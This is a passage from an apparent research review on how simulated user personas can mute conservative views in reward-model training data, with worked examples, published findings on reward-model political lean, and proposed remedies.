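Substitution still affects the reward model because it changes the choices recorded under the conservative label. At a rate of 20%, the model still ranks the right-leaning answer first for conservatives, and the order reverses only when the rate exceeds 50%. Even below 50%, substitution narrows the gap between the two answers' scores, which can change which answer wins when other qualities also count. If the left-leaning answer earned one extra point for its tone, the right-leaning answer would win with the accurate gap of 1.39 but lose with the narrowed gap of 0.75.

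When a developer doesn't know which group each user belongs to, the reward model has to infer the groups from the users' choices, which it can't do from anonymous pairs alone. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split could come from users who are all undecided, from two firm camps, or from users who would rather not choose and pick at random when forced. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and shows that two choices from each person can reveal how much people differ.

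Synthetic datasets usually record which persona made each choice, so a developer can easily get this information. But repeated choices show how much the simulated users differ, not how much real people do. In the example, two randomly chosen real users disagree 50% of the time, while one user asked twice gives different answers 32% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues explain that the gap between these rates measures lasting disagreement between people. Substitution reduces this gap from 18 percentage points to about 12. The developer would correctly conclude that users disagree but would underestimate how much.

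Muting a group also makes it harder to tell apart from other groups. Starting from even odds, four choices on questions like this one would usually be enough to identify a conservative with about 95% confidence under the true probabilities. With 20% substitution, it would take about six. A reward model that learns user types from a few choices might therefore merge muted conservatives with moderates or liberals.

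Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a reward model can fail to tell groups of users apart even without political muting. The method they studied summarises each user's past choices as a list of numbers and uses it to adjust the reward. It could separate two types of user on a simple dataset about pets. On more varied data, where users valued different qualities such as honesty or helpfulness, the types merged into one cluster. The reward model then no longer used the user information and gave everyone the same scores.

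To confirm this, Kim and Kim reversed every choice a user had made. A working model should have produced a very different summary, but the merged model's summary barely changed. They suggest that noisy choices make the summaries unreliable, and that the reward model can often predict choices well enough from the answers alone. Muted personas could plausibly worsen both problems, though the study didn't test such personas.

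PAL, Chen and colleagues' system, places every user somewhere between its learned prototypes. If training on simulated users puts the most conservative prototype too close to the centre, PAL can't place a real conservative beyond it, however many choices that person makes. Only retraining the prototypes on real users' choices could fix this.

### Tests that share the error

A developer who tests the reward model on more choices from the same generator may not notice any of these problems. In PERSONA, for example, Castricato and colleagues set aside half of each persona's pairs for testing, including 50 on prompts they did not use for training. But a persona that is too mild in the training pairs is probably too mild in the test pairs as well.

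If substitution is frequent enough, such a test can give the worse reward model a higher score. Suppose the substitution rate in the example rises to 60%. Simulated conservatives then choose the right-leaning answer only 44% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices predicts the left-leaning answer for everyone. The table compares this reward model with one that correctly predicts what real conservatives prefer.

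| Reward model | Simulated choices predicted correctly (%) | Real choices predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulated users | 68 | 50 |
| Knows real users' preferences | 62 | 80 |

A developer relying on the simulated test would choose the reward model that mispredicts real conservatives' answers 80% of the time. At the original 20% rate, the two reward models would agree on each group's answer and be equally accurate, so the developer could not tell from the test that one of them understated how strongly conservatives felt.

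Using a different model as the judge helps only if it doesn't share the generator's preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained smaller "student" models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students' answers. For each pair of judges, they measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates, as a percentage of that average. A score of 25% could mean that a judge gave its own student a win rate of 50% when the average was 40%.

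The favouritism scores averaged 24% to 28% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16% to 22% for Llama and Gemini. They were close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, possibly because those two models have similar preferences. If so, replacing one with the other would not expose an error they share. The favouritism grew with the proportion of synthetic training data and was strongest on subjective questions. The main experiment trained models on complete answers, not preference pairs, and did not examine politics, but it shows how a generator's preferences can affect both training and evaluation.

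Studies with real users have found errors that model judges miss. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared human and model judgements using conversations from 50 real users. People rated personalised answers as no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges gave inflated scores that matched human preferences poorly. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users of a personalised research tool also found errors that model judges had missed.

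Simulated users can even pick the wrong design. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the four chatbots based on participants' real conversations. It ranked the chatbot trained on pooled ratings above the one trained on each person's own ratings, whereas the participants slightly preferred the second. The difference was small, so the reversal may not mean much, but a developer comparing a pooled reward model with a pluralistic one needs a test that can detect differences of that size.

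## Do existing reward models lean the way this argument predicts?

If generators tone down conservative views more than liberal ones when simulating users, reward models trained on those simulated users should score left-leaning answers too high and predict conservatives' choices worst. Researchers have found reward models that lean left, but none of those models were trained on simulated partisans, and some were trained on no political preferences at all, so their lean must have at least one other source.

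### The missing experiment

In a direct test, several hundred conservatives and liberals would describe their views in detail and then choose between pairs of answers to political questions. A safety-trained generator would simulate each person's choices between the same pairs. Researchers would train one reward model on the people's choices and another on the simulated ones, with the same starting model, settings and number of pairs. They would then compare both models' predictions with choices made by other conservatives and liberals.

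For each group g, the damage done by simulation is the difference between two errors:

$$L_g = E_g^{\text{sim}} - E_g^{\text{real}}$$

Here E is the error in each reward model's predictions of that group's new choices. The asymmetry is L for conservatives minus L for liberals. Taking differences removes much of the error that the two reward models share. For example, if conservatives' choices are harder to predict in general, both errors rise and L stays about the same.

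The error has to be measured by comparing probabilities, not just predicted winners, because moderate substitution weakens a preference without reversing it. In the previous section's example, substitution lowered the conservatives' preference from 80% to 68%, and 100 independent choices would usually be enough to detect an error of that size.

Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. First, people who hold the views should write some of the candidate answers, because otherwise both reward models would learn from the same mild options. Second, researchers should train a third reward model on the real choices, with enough of them reversed at random to match the generator's overall error rate. If this model served conservatives as badly as the one trained on simulated choices, the number of errors would matter more than their political direction.

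We found no published study that runs this test, but two contain parts of it. In 1,855 trials, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the same four conversations that a participant had ranked. Each ranking of four contains six pairs, so their released data could supply about 11,000 pairs for each of two reward models, one trained on the participants' rankings and one on GPT-4o's. However, they didn't train any model on GPT-4o's simulated rankings, and PRISM's standard questions don't cover party or ideology.

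Their analysis does give some indication of what a reward model would learn. Simulated users favored longer answers, more specific answers and answers that flattered or agreed with the user about as much as real users did, so a reward model trained on either set of preferences would learn much the same style preferences. GPT-4o's rankings were also no less accurate for conversations about controversial subjects than for others, which is weak evidence against a problem specific to politics. But all four chatbots were versions of Llama, and they may have differed more in length and warmth than in political position.

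*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from real partisans rather than simulated ones. The researchers had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate answers to prompts about gender. A model without safety filtering wrote the answers, so they were blunter than those in most preference datasets. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, with equal numbers from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings improved by 5.0 percentage points more on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

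Feedback from real political groups can therefore produce measurably different models. Emotional awareness is not a political position, though, and members of each group often disagreed with one another. When they rated how toxic the answers were, liberals scored 0.39 for agreement and conservatives 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Simulated users would have to preserve both the differences between the groups and the disagreement within them.

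### Scores for left-leaning and right-leaning statements

The best-known evidence of a lean comes from Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic in similar style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement favored more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning statement favored less regulation to promote innovation and growth. They then scored every statement with three openly available reward models.

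All three reward models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was larger in the larger models. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not have caused the larger gap. All three date from 2023, and the companies behind the leading chatbots keep their reward models private.

The researchers next tried to remove political preferences from the training. They started from base models in the Pythia family, at three sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained them to score true statements above false ones. Each model learned from one of four collections:

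- TruthfulQA, which has questions designed to elicit common falsehoods
- FEVER, which has claims about people, places and things drawn from Wikipedia
- SciQ, which has school-style science questions
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote

Fulay and colleagues searched the collections for political content, found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the trained reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher. The lean usually grew with size here too, and this comparison is cleaner because the models belong to one family and were trained on the same data.

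For some of the topics, the table shows the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, calculated from the paper's regression. Negative numbers mean a left lean.

| Topic | Three existing reward models | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
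| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Reward models can use different scales, so these gaps can't be compared directly between the two columns or with those in the previous section's example. Topics can still be compared within each column. These reward models score right-leaning statements above left-leaning ones on tax but far below them on climate, which a single left-right slant would not explain. A developer who checked only tax questions would conclude that the models leaned slightly right.

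### Why a lean is weak evidence against persona data

The reward models trained on facts leaned left even though that training used no data from real or simulated partisans and their Pythia starting models had no safety tuning. A left lean in a reward model therefore does not show that its training data muted conservative views. A developer who finds such a lean after training on simulated users needs to know how the same starting model would have scored the statements after training on other data.

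The source of the lean in these models is unclear. False statements and right-leaning ones may share some stylistic feature, such as more words like "not". Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, but not for the other three collections. This suggests that style matters for the GPT-4 and Gemini facts.

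In the models trained on facts, the gap is largest on labour unions, where the statements are mostly about values, and small on climate change. If the gap arose mainly because left-leaning statements are more often accurate on subjects such as climate, it should be largest there. Pretraining may instead have taught the models to associate left-leaning prose with reliable sources, but this experiment can't confirm that.

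A safety-trained model, GPT-3.5, wrote the test statements for both sides, which also complicates the results. Fulay and colleagues checked the statements by having Gemma 2B, a small Google model, estimate how likely each was to be liberal or conservative. Gemma gave the correct label an average probability of 0.81 for left-leaning statements and 0.65 for right-leaning ones. Gemma may be worse at recognizing conservatism, or GPT-3.5 may have written milder conservative statements. For example, one conservative statement about early education used language more typical of the left to argue for parents' freedom to choose.

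Softened statements could hide part of a lean by making the two sides more alike, but the sample also includes a pair that could exaggerate it. On LGBTQ+ rights, the left-leaning statement supports equal rights and protections, while the right-leaning one restricts marriage to a man and a woman and also claims that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. A reward model could give the right-leaning statement a lower score because of that added attack, without penalizing every conservative position on marriage. Statements written by committed people on each side would give a better measure.

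### Closest to less-educated Southerners

Elle tested seven open reward models in 2024 and found a pattern that seems to contradict a left lean. The models' scores best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high for agreement with the models, while some religious groups and people with strong political ideologies ranked low.

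The method turns reward scores into a simulated set of survey answers. For a question q with a set of possible answers C, the share assigned to answer c is

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Elle compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 questions from Pew surveys. When the answers form a scale, the comparison uses the average distance that answers would have to move along it to make the two distributions identical. The match score is 1 minus that distance as a fraction of the scale's full length, so a score of 1 means that the distributions are already identical.

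This measure can rank a divided group above a liberal one even when the reward model leans left. Suppose a question has two answers and the reward model scores the left-leaning one half a point higher. The formula then gives that answer 62%. The groups in this table are invented.

| Group | Choosing the left-leaning answer (%) | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 95 | 0.67 |
| Divided, slightly conservative | 45 | 0.83 |
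| Very conservative | 10 | 0.48 |

The reward model agrees with the very liberal group about which answer is better, but it matches the divided group best because its scores are close together. Fulay and colleagues looked at which side scored higher, while Elle looked at the whole spread of answers. Both results can therefore be true of the same model, and both studies included UltraRM, one of the largest models in each. The pattern also resembles what Santurkar and colleagues found in early base models, whose answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics.

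The scale of the rewards also affects the result. If the gap in the example were 1.5 points instead of half a point, the left-leaning answer would receive 82%, and the very liberal group would become the best match, at 0.87. A chatbot's developer can produce a similar change by letting training move the chatbot further. So even when a reward model matches a divided group well, a chatbot trained with it may still lean.

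The two studies also asked about different things. Pew's questions cover science and personal relationships as well as party politics, and one asks how likely it is that robots will take over the respondent's type of work. People who live in the South or have little formal education are also not necessarily conservative. Elle's results do show fairly clearly that strong partisans were poorly represented across models built by different teams. The seven models' rankings of party groups correlated at 0.83 on average.

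### Telling a reward model who the user is

A developer might try to correct a lean by adding a description of the user to an ordinary reward model's prompt. Elle tried three versions: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait with its answer. The effects were small, and the reward models mostly matched the target groups better without the description.

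Those reward models were not trained on data that linked descriptions to choices. The result is therefore evidence against prompting an off-the-shelf reward model, but only weak evidence about one that a developer trains on the descriptions and choices of thousands of users. If a language model simulated those users, the training might teach the reward model to score responses for a "conservative" user according to how that language model portrays conservatives.

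Some reward models react strongly to a description of the user, but not in a consistent direction. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote one answer to each of 127 questions. Three reward models scored each answer with no user description and with each of six psychological profiles. For an anxious, vulnerable user, ArmoRM's scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations and Skywork's fell by 1.12. For a driven, assertive user, ArmoRM's rose by 0.31 and Skywork's fell by 1.02. The third model's scores also fell with both profiles.

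Harry and colleagues interpret this as one reward model favouring vulnerable users and another penalizing them, and warn that a chatbot could inherit either tendency. The experiment doesn't establish that, because they scored only one answer per question and so couldn't see whether the profiles changed any rankings. A profile that lowers every answer's score by the same amount leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

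Their profiles were also psychological rather than political. A political version of the test would have a reward model score one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, first for a liberal user and then for a conservative one, and measure how much the gap between the two scores changed. Comparing that change with real people's choices would show whether the reward model understated or exaggerated the disagreement between liberals and conservatives.

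### Values from the starting model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* traces some of a reward model's values to the language model it was built on. The researchers examined ten leading open reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer.

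They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion, which covers relationships (such as "love" and "family"). Reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For a question about the worst thing ever, the pattern flipped, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with the words.

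The ten finished reward models differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on identical preference data with identical settings, and saved a copy of each every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then levelled off without closing.

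In further runs, they varied the source and amount of data. The source made little difference, but more data helped, and removing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. But reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method deliberately preserved more of the starting model.

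The starting models in the controlled experiment had already gone through instruction training, which could have created the difference. To check, the researchers measured the probability that each version of Llama and Gemma assigned to the agency and communion words. The same difference appeared in the versions that had only been pretrained. This is good evidence that the difference begins in pretraining, although it doesn't identify which texts or training choices produced it.

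For questions about the best thing, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma reward models did, while Gemma reward models ranked words about care, loyalty and purity higher. These results don't measure a left-right lean or translate neatly into one, because each family scored higher on some concerns that liberals stress and some that conservatives stress.

The experiment shows that a reward model's values can come from somewhere other than its preference data, and that a realistic amount of training may not remove them. Large persona datasets such as PERSONA have more than 100,000 pairs, but only some of them concern any one political subject. A starting model's lean on abortion or immigration could therefore survive training because so few pairs address it. To separate inherited lean from lean in the data, a developer could train each of two different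 starting models separately on the simulated choices and on real ones. If a shift appeared with the simulated choices in both, it would be hard to attribute to either starting model.

### Slanted arguments and Swiss politicians

In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) report the nearest experiment on politically skewed synthetic data. They trained opinion models, which predict one person's political positions, rather than reward models, which score answers. But they changed the slant of the training text and measured the effect on the left and right separately, which is much of what the missing test of reward models would involve.

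The researchers modelled 18 candidates in Switzerland's 2023 national elections, three from each of six parties. Each had answered 60 policy questions, which the researchers reduced to yes or no. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each candidate's answers to 48 questions and tested it on the other 12. Each copy first learned from examples that combined a synthetic argument with the candidate's real answer. It then wrote its own reasoning and received a reward when its conclusion matched the candidate's answer.

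In the standard version, a larger Llama model wrote arguments for both sides of every question. For the comparison, a newer Llama model wrote one set of progressive arguments and one set of conservative ones. Progressive arguments made the models of right-wing candidates much less accurate, a larger drop than conservative arguments caused in the models of left-wing candidates. Neither set consistently improved the models of candidates on its own side.

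This fits the substitution arithmetic, in which a slant most harms the group furthest from it and helps the nearby group little. It also shows that slanted text can do harm even when the recorded answers are accurate, since the candidates' own answers guided both stages. Simulated users could introduce errors into both the text and the answers. But 48 questions per person is very little data, and a reward model trained on many real choices might recover from slanted examples more easily.

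There were only six candidates each on the left and right, and all the models in this comparison started from Llama 3.1 8B. The standard arguments came from a different version of Llama than the slanted ones, so comparing them changed the writer as well as the slant. The comparison between the two slanted sets doesn't have that problem.

With the standard arguments, models of right-wing candidates moved left on a map of Swiss politics, while models of left-wing and centrist candidates moved right and became more conservative. Conservative arguments produced almost the same shifts. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that the movement toward the centre came from the starting model, not the arguments, which would fit the evidence that reward models inherit values.

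They also tested whether right-wing candidates were harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the model's politics. They reversed every answer, which roughly turned right-wing candidates into left-wing ones and vice versa, and retrained the models. If the model's lean had caused the whole difference, the reversed right-wing candidates should have been about as easy to predict as the original left-wing ones. Their scores improved but did not reach that level, while the reversed left-wing candidates fell to roughly the right's original level. The gap may therefore come partly from the starting model's politics and partly from how these right-wing candidates answered. The same could be true of a reward model that predicts conservatives less accurately than liberals, even if it learned from their real choices.

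## What reduces the skew, and what does each remedy cost?

Developers suppress some views on purpose, so anyone proposing a remedy has to say which views it should restore. Simulated conservatives ought to include people who firmly oppose immigration. Some real users also enjoy racial abuse, but it is up to the developer whether to simulate them.

A developer can intervene at any step, from the choice of generator to the final test. Most studies of these remedies measure whether they made simulated people more lifelike. None compared reward models trained on simulated partisans with and without the remedy, so the effect on reward models remains a prediction.

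### Base models with long life stories

One option is to generate the data with a model that has not been safety-tuned. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* that tuned models typically have 50% to 100% higher perplexity on real Reddit comments than base models of the same size. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each word, so lower is better.

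A base model only continues text, so it has to be given words that a particular person might have said. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, produced such text by simulating interviews. A base model answered open questions from an oral history project, starting with its character's life story, and could see its earlier answers. A second, instruction-tuned model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into computer code, but did not screen them for opinions. This produced about 40,000 life stories, averaging about 2,500 tokens each. The researchers then asked each character about traits such as age, education and party, and matched the characters to real survey respondents.

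Five base models simulated how Democrats and Republicans would answer Pew questions about how moral, intelligent and open-minded members of each party are. The error is the distance the simulated answers would have to move to match the real ones. When the models were given only a list of demographic facts, the error averaged 0.19 for Democrats and 0.24 for Republicans. When they were given life stories, it fell to 0.09 and 0.14. The gap between the parties did not shrink, and all five models still simulated Republicans less accurately.

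The simulated partisans also remained too mild. Real Democrats and Republicans differed by about 1.6 points in their ratings of each party, while simulated ones given life stories differed by 0.7 to 1.3. A more elaborate system built on GPT-4o came closer to the real averages, but its partisans were too uniform, so its gap relative to the spread of individual answers was about 65% larger than the real one. GPT-4o was the only safety-trained model in the comparison, and its prompting was different too, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of life stories than about the effect of omitting safety tuning.

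Moon and colleagues used similar life stories to simulate a game in which people divide money with a stranger whose party they know. In a 2014 study, real Democrats gave 0.66 more to a member of their own party than to a member of the other party, and real Republicans gave 0.65 more. The table shows this difference for three base models.

| Base model | Democrats, short description | Republicans, short description | Democrats, life story | Republicans, life story |
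|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.66 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With short descriptions, all three models understated Republicans' favouritism, and two overstated Democrats'. Safety tuning can't be the reason, because these are base models, which have none. Using life stories instead brought the results for both parties close to the human figures.

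The life stories alone were not enough. The researchers also told the model the year and repeatedly reminded it of the character's identity and group. Without those two additions, the Republican characters Mistral played showed no favouritism. A life story can also make characters too partisan. In a 2015 trust game, the figure for Mistral's Republicans was 1.17 with a short description and 1.37 with a life story, compared with 1.22 for real people.

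Writing and filtering the stories takes a lot of computing, and their length adds to the computing needed for every later choice. Moon and colleagues also warn that base models reproduce prejudice along with disagreement. A developer would have to filter the output, and a safety-trained filter could bring back the original skew.

### Several generators

Mixing generators reduces the skew only if they have different defaults. In the earlier immigration example, the generator chose the right-leaning answer 20% of the time by default, and substitution in 20% of cases produced a pooled reward gap of −0.24. If a developer used three generators equally, two with that default and one with a default of 50%, the average default would rise to 30% and the gap would shrink to −0.16.

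No published study seems to have tested whether combining different models reduces the skew in simulated partisans, but the related evidence is discouraging. Chinese and Western models share many leanings, and Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model for diverse answers worked better than combining 21 models.

### Tuning the generator on real people

A small amount of human data can restore much of the variety that a tuned model lacks. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, had GPT-4.1 simulate 929 Americans in an experiment about attacking defended targets. Each participant estimated where the defences were. Real people gave 340 different combinations of estimates, and GPT-4.1 gave 19. After training on about 30 people's responses, it gave between 244 and 374, depending on how the researchers chose the 30. The distance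 between simulated and real answers at least halved in every ethnic group.

The tuned models' answers still matched those of White participants best, even when the training sample drew equally on each ethnic group. The models also failed to reproduce the original study's statistical findings. The experiment did not include political groups, but it suggests that the narrowing of a tuned model's answers is fairly easy to reverse.

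In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 74 South Koreans' judgements of true and false claims about COVID-19, then used it to simulate 1,392 others. In one test, they measured how well the simulation reproduced the links between people's traits and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. It scored 0.85 overall, 0.73 among liberals and 0.40 among conservatives, where 1 is a perfect match.

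The conservative score is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.65. Conservatives did slightly better than liberals on another measure, the distance between the simulated and real spread of scores. The researchers didn't break down the untuned models' results by politics, so tuning may have narrowed or widened the gap. The training sample may have been too small, since it contained only about 11 conservatives if it had the same political mix as everyone else. A developer using this method should recruit extra people from the groups that the generator simulates worst.

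Another approach rewards a simulator for sounding like a particular person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, showed a judge model a user's past messages, the user's real next message and a simulated one. The judge gave a score s from 1, if the real message seemed more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the simulated one did. The simulator's reward was

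$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

With the cap at 5, a simulator gains nothing by seeming much more human than the real person, as simulators did in early trials. When people had to pick the real message, they chose the simulated one 57% of the time in chatbot conversations and 50% on Reddit.

A rate above 50% means that the simulated messages fitted people's expectations of the user better than the user's own messages did. With partisans, such a reward could favour caricature, especially if the judge has a stereotyped idea of how conservatives write. The main results pool all users, so they don't show whether this happened. The method also needs a substantial history for each person; this study required at least six chatbot conversations or eight Reddit threads.

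### Even-handed answers in the model's own voice

Developers have put more work into making chatbots treat the two sides alike. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give an example of unequal treatment in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they made the same request about Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a narrower critique.

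Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and makes matching requests about the two subjects in each pair. One score measures how similar the two answers are in tone and framing, and another measures how fully the model complies with each request. Both scores are necessary because a model could be consistent just by hedging everything, or could comply with every request by writing propaganda for anyone.

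To improve both scores, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. For half the prompts, a judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample, and helpful answers midway between the two received the highest reward. For the other half, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

| Model | Consistent tone (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Anthropic's even-handedness test (%) |
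|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |

Anthropic's public test also uses paired requests, and counts a model as fair if it helps both sides or declines both requests when they are unacceptable. OpenAI's evaluation, as Phan and colleagues describe it, scores single answers for five kinds of bias. These tests measure how a chatbot treats political subjects and requests, not how accurately it portrays a conservative or a liberal.

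A more balanced default can spread the error across both groups rather than remove it. In the immigration example, substitution left conservatives choosing the right-leaning answer 68% of the time and liberals 20%. If training moved the generator's default from 20% to 50%, the figures would be 74% and 26%, which would balance the pooled reward model but understate how strongly each group leans. If training also made the generator use its default twice as often, the figures would be 68% and 32%, no more accurate for conservatives than before and less accurate for liberals.

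The training could have that second effect because it rewards the midpoint. A simulated conservative's speech against immigration should sound like the right-leaning sample, which receives a lower reward. The trained Qwen model's own policy preferences did become more centrist. Its writing might resemble that of the tuned Llama model in Tam's study, which described partisan organisations from an outsider's perspective.

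But the training also rewards a model for carrying out one-sided requests, which might make it more willing to speak for either side. Phan and colleagues report no experiment with personas, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger. Instructions alone seem less promising. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness instructions, tone became more consistent, but helpfulness fell at about the same rate.

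### Personas who break the pattern

Stereotypes do the most harm to people who disagree with their own side. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, try to preserve such disagreements with a method called QuirkyMind. It turns a persona into numbers that the model takes as input alongside the text. Training adjusts them over several simulated conversation turns, moving them closer to the person's real answers and further from the alternatives.

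The researchers tested three small models on Pew survey questions. On politics, accuracy rose from 13.8% to 48.4% for Llama and 47.2% for Mistral. Qwen averaged 30.8%, but its results varied widely between runs. On religion, Llama got slightly worse and the other two improved by three to six points.

All three models began at exactly 13.8% on politics, which suggests they were giving everyone the same answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting that failure rather than from understanding unusual people. The political results also combine typical and atypical personas from both parties.

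The method may also increase exaggeration. On a separate dataset of everyday, non-political personas, it scored 0.86 on a measure of stereotyping, compared with 0.73 for ordinary fine-tuning. Nudo and colleagues' detailed profiles had a similar drawback, so a developer using either approach should measure exaggeration as well as accuracy.

### Repairing the data

The easiest remedy is to record every refusal with the persona and question that caused it, so that the developer can weight the remaining answers to compensate. At Llama 4 Scout's refusal rates, counting each conservative answer 1.12 times would restore the balance between conservatives and liberals. If refusals were unrelated to the persona's choice, this would remove the pooled gap of −0.07. If the model refused only when the persona would have chosen the right-leaning answer, weighting would reduce the gap from −0.18 to −0.11.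 The developer can't recover the missing opinions from the log, but can use it to find which personas and questions have missing answers.

More ambitious weighting uses published surveys. In *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025), a language model writes many varied profiles, and a regression selects a small set and weights them so that their combined answers match the real public's. Across 14 Pew surveys, the average squared error on new questions was 0.014, which means the predicted share choosing an answer was typically off by about 12 percentage points. Each survey cost about 80 cents.

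Reweighting simulated personas can't add a view that none of them expresses. If every persona picks the milder of two answers, that answer gets 100% under any weighting. Reweighting also matches a population's totals without checking that each persona resembles the people it describes. A persona labelled liberal could receive a large weight because it answers like a conservative. For a pluralistic reward model, a developer would need to fit the weights separately to each group's survey answers.

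A small human sample can also correct a simulated average directly. Choi and colleagues tested a formula for this:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\hat{y}_{\text{rest}} - \hat{y}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here ȳ is the real average in the sample, and the two ŷ terms are the simulated averages for everyone else and for the people in the sample. The formula starts from the real average and uses the simulation only to estimate how the rest of the population differs from the sample. The setting λ is larger when the simulated answers track the real ones well.

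The correction moved the least accurate simulator's average rating of false claims from 1.77 to 2.12, closer to the true value of 2.04. It moved another simulator's average from 2.02 to 2.11, further from the true value. The correction is therefore useful mainly when the simulator is badly wrong. It also produces an average rather than individual choices, so it can show which preference data need replacing but can't supply the replacements.

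Replacing the worst data with human choices is more reliable, but replacing only a little of it has little effect. If real people supplied a quarter of the conservative choices in the immigration example, the recorded preference would rise only from 68% to 71%. At the prices Lambert quotes, replacing 5,000 choices in a dataset of 100,000 would cost at least $5,000 to $50,000, compared with $100,000 to $1 million for replacing all 100,000. People who hold the missing views should also write some of the candidate answers.

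### Reward models that people can inspect

A reward model can learn about a user from their real choices instead of from a generator's simulation of them. On the PRISM portion of Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, selected examples of a participant's past choices raised the largest Llama model's accuracy from 54.4% to 57.8%. With a written profile alone, accuracy was 53.8%.

The profile may have lost information, or the model writing it may have fallen back on a stereotype. Using the raw choices avoids the risk of stereotyping, but the gain is small, on a second dataset the result depended on the model, and the researchers did not compare political groups.

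Another approach makes the reward itself readable. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 separately scored behaviours and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{89} w_k\, s_k(x, y)$$

A language model scores an answer on each behaviour, and training on ranked answers sets the weight of each score. The model scores liberal and conservative argument separately, so an answer that argues both sides gets different scores from one that argues neither.

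The researchers raised the reward's weight on conservative argument and lowered its weight on liberal argument by the same amount. They then trained three models on answers selected with the new reward. All three moved right, including on topics left out of the training. The adjustment could shift a model's lean by about as much as existing chatbots differ from one another, so a careless adjustment could easily replace one lean with another.

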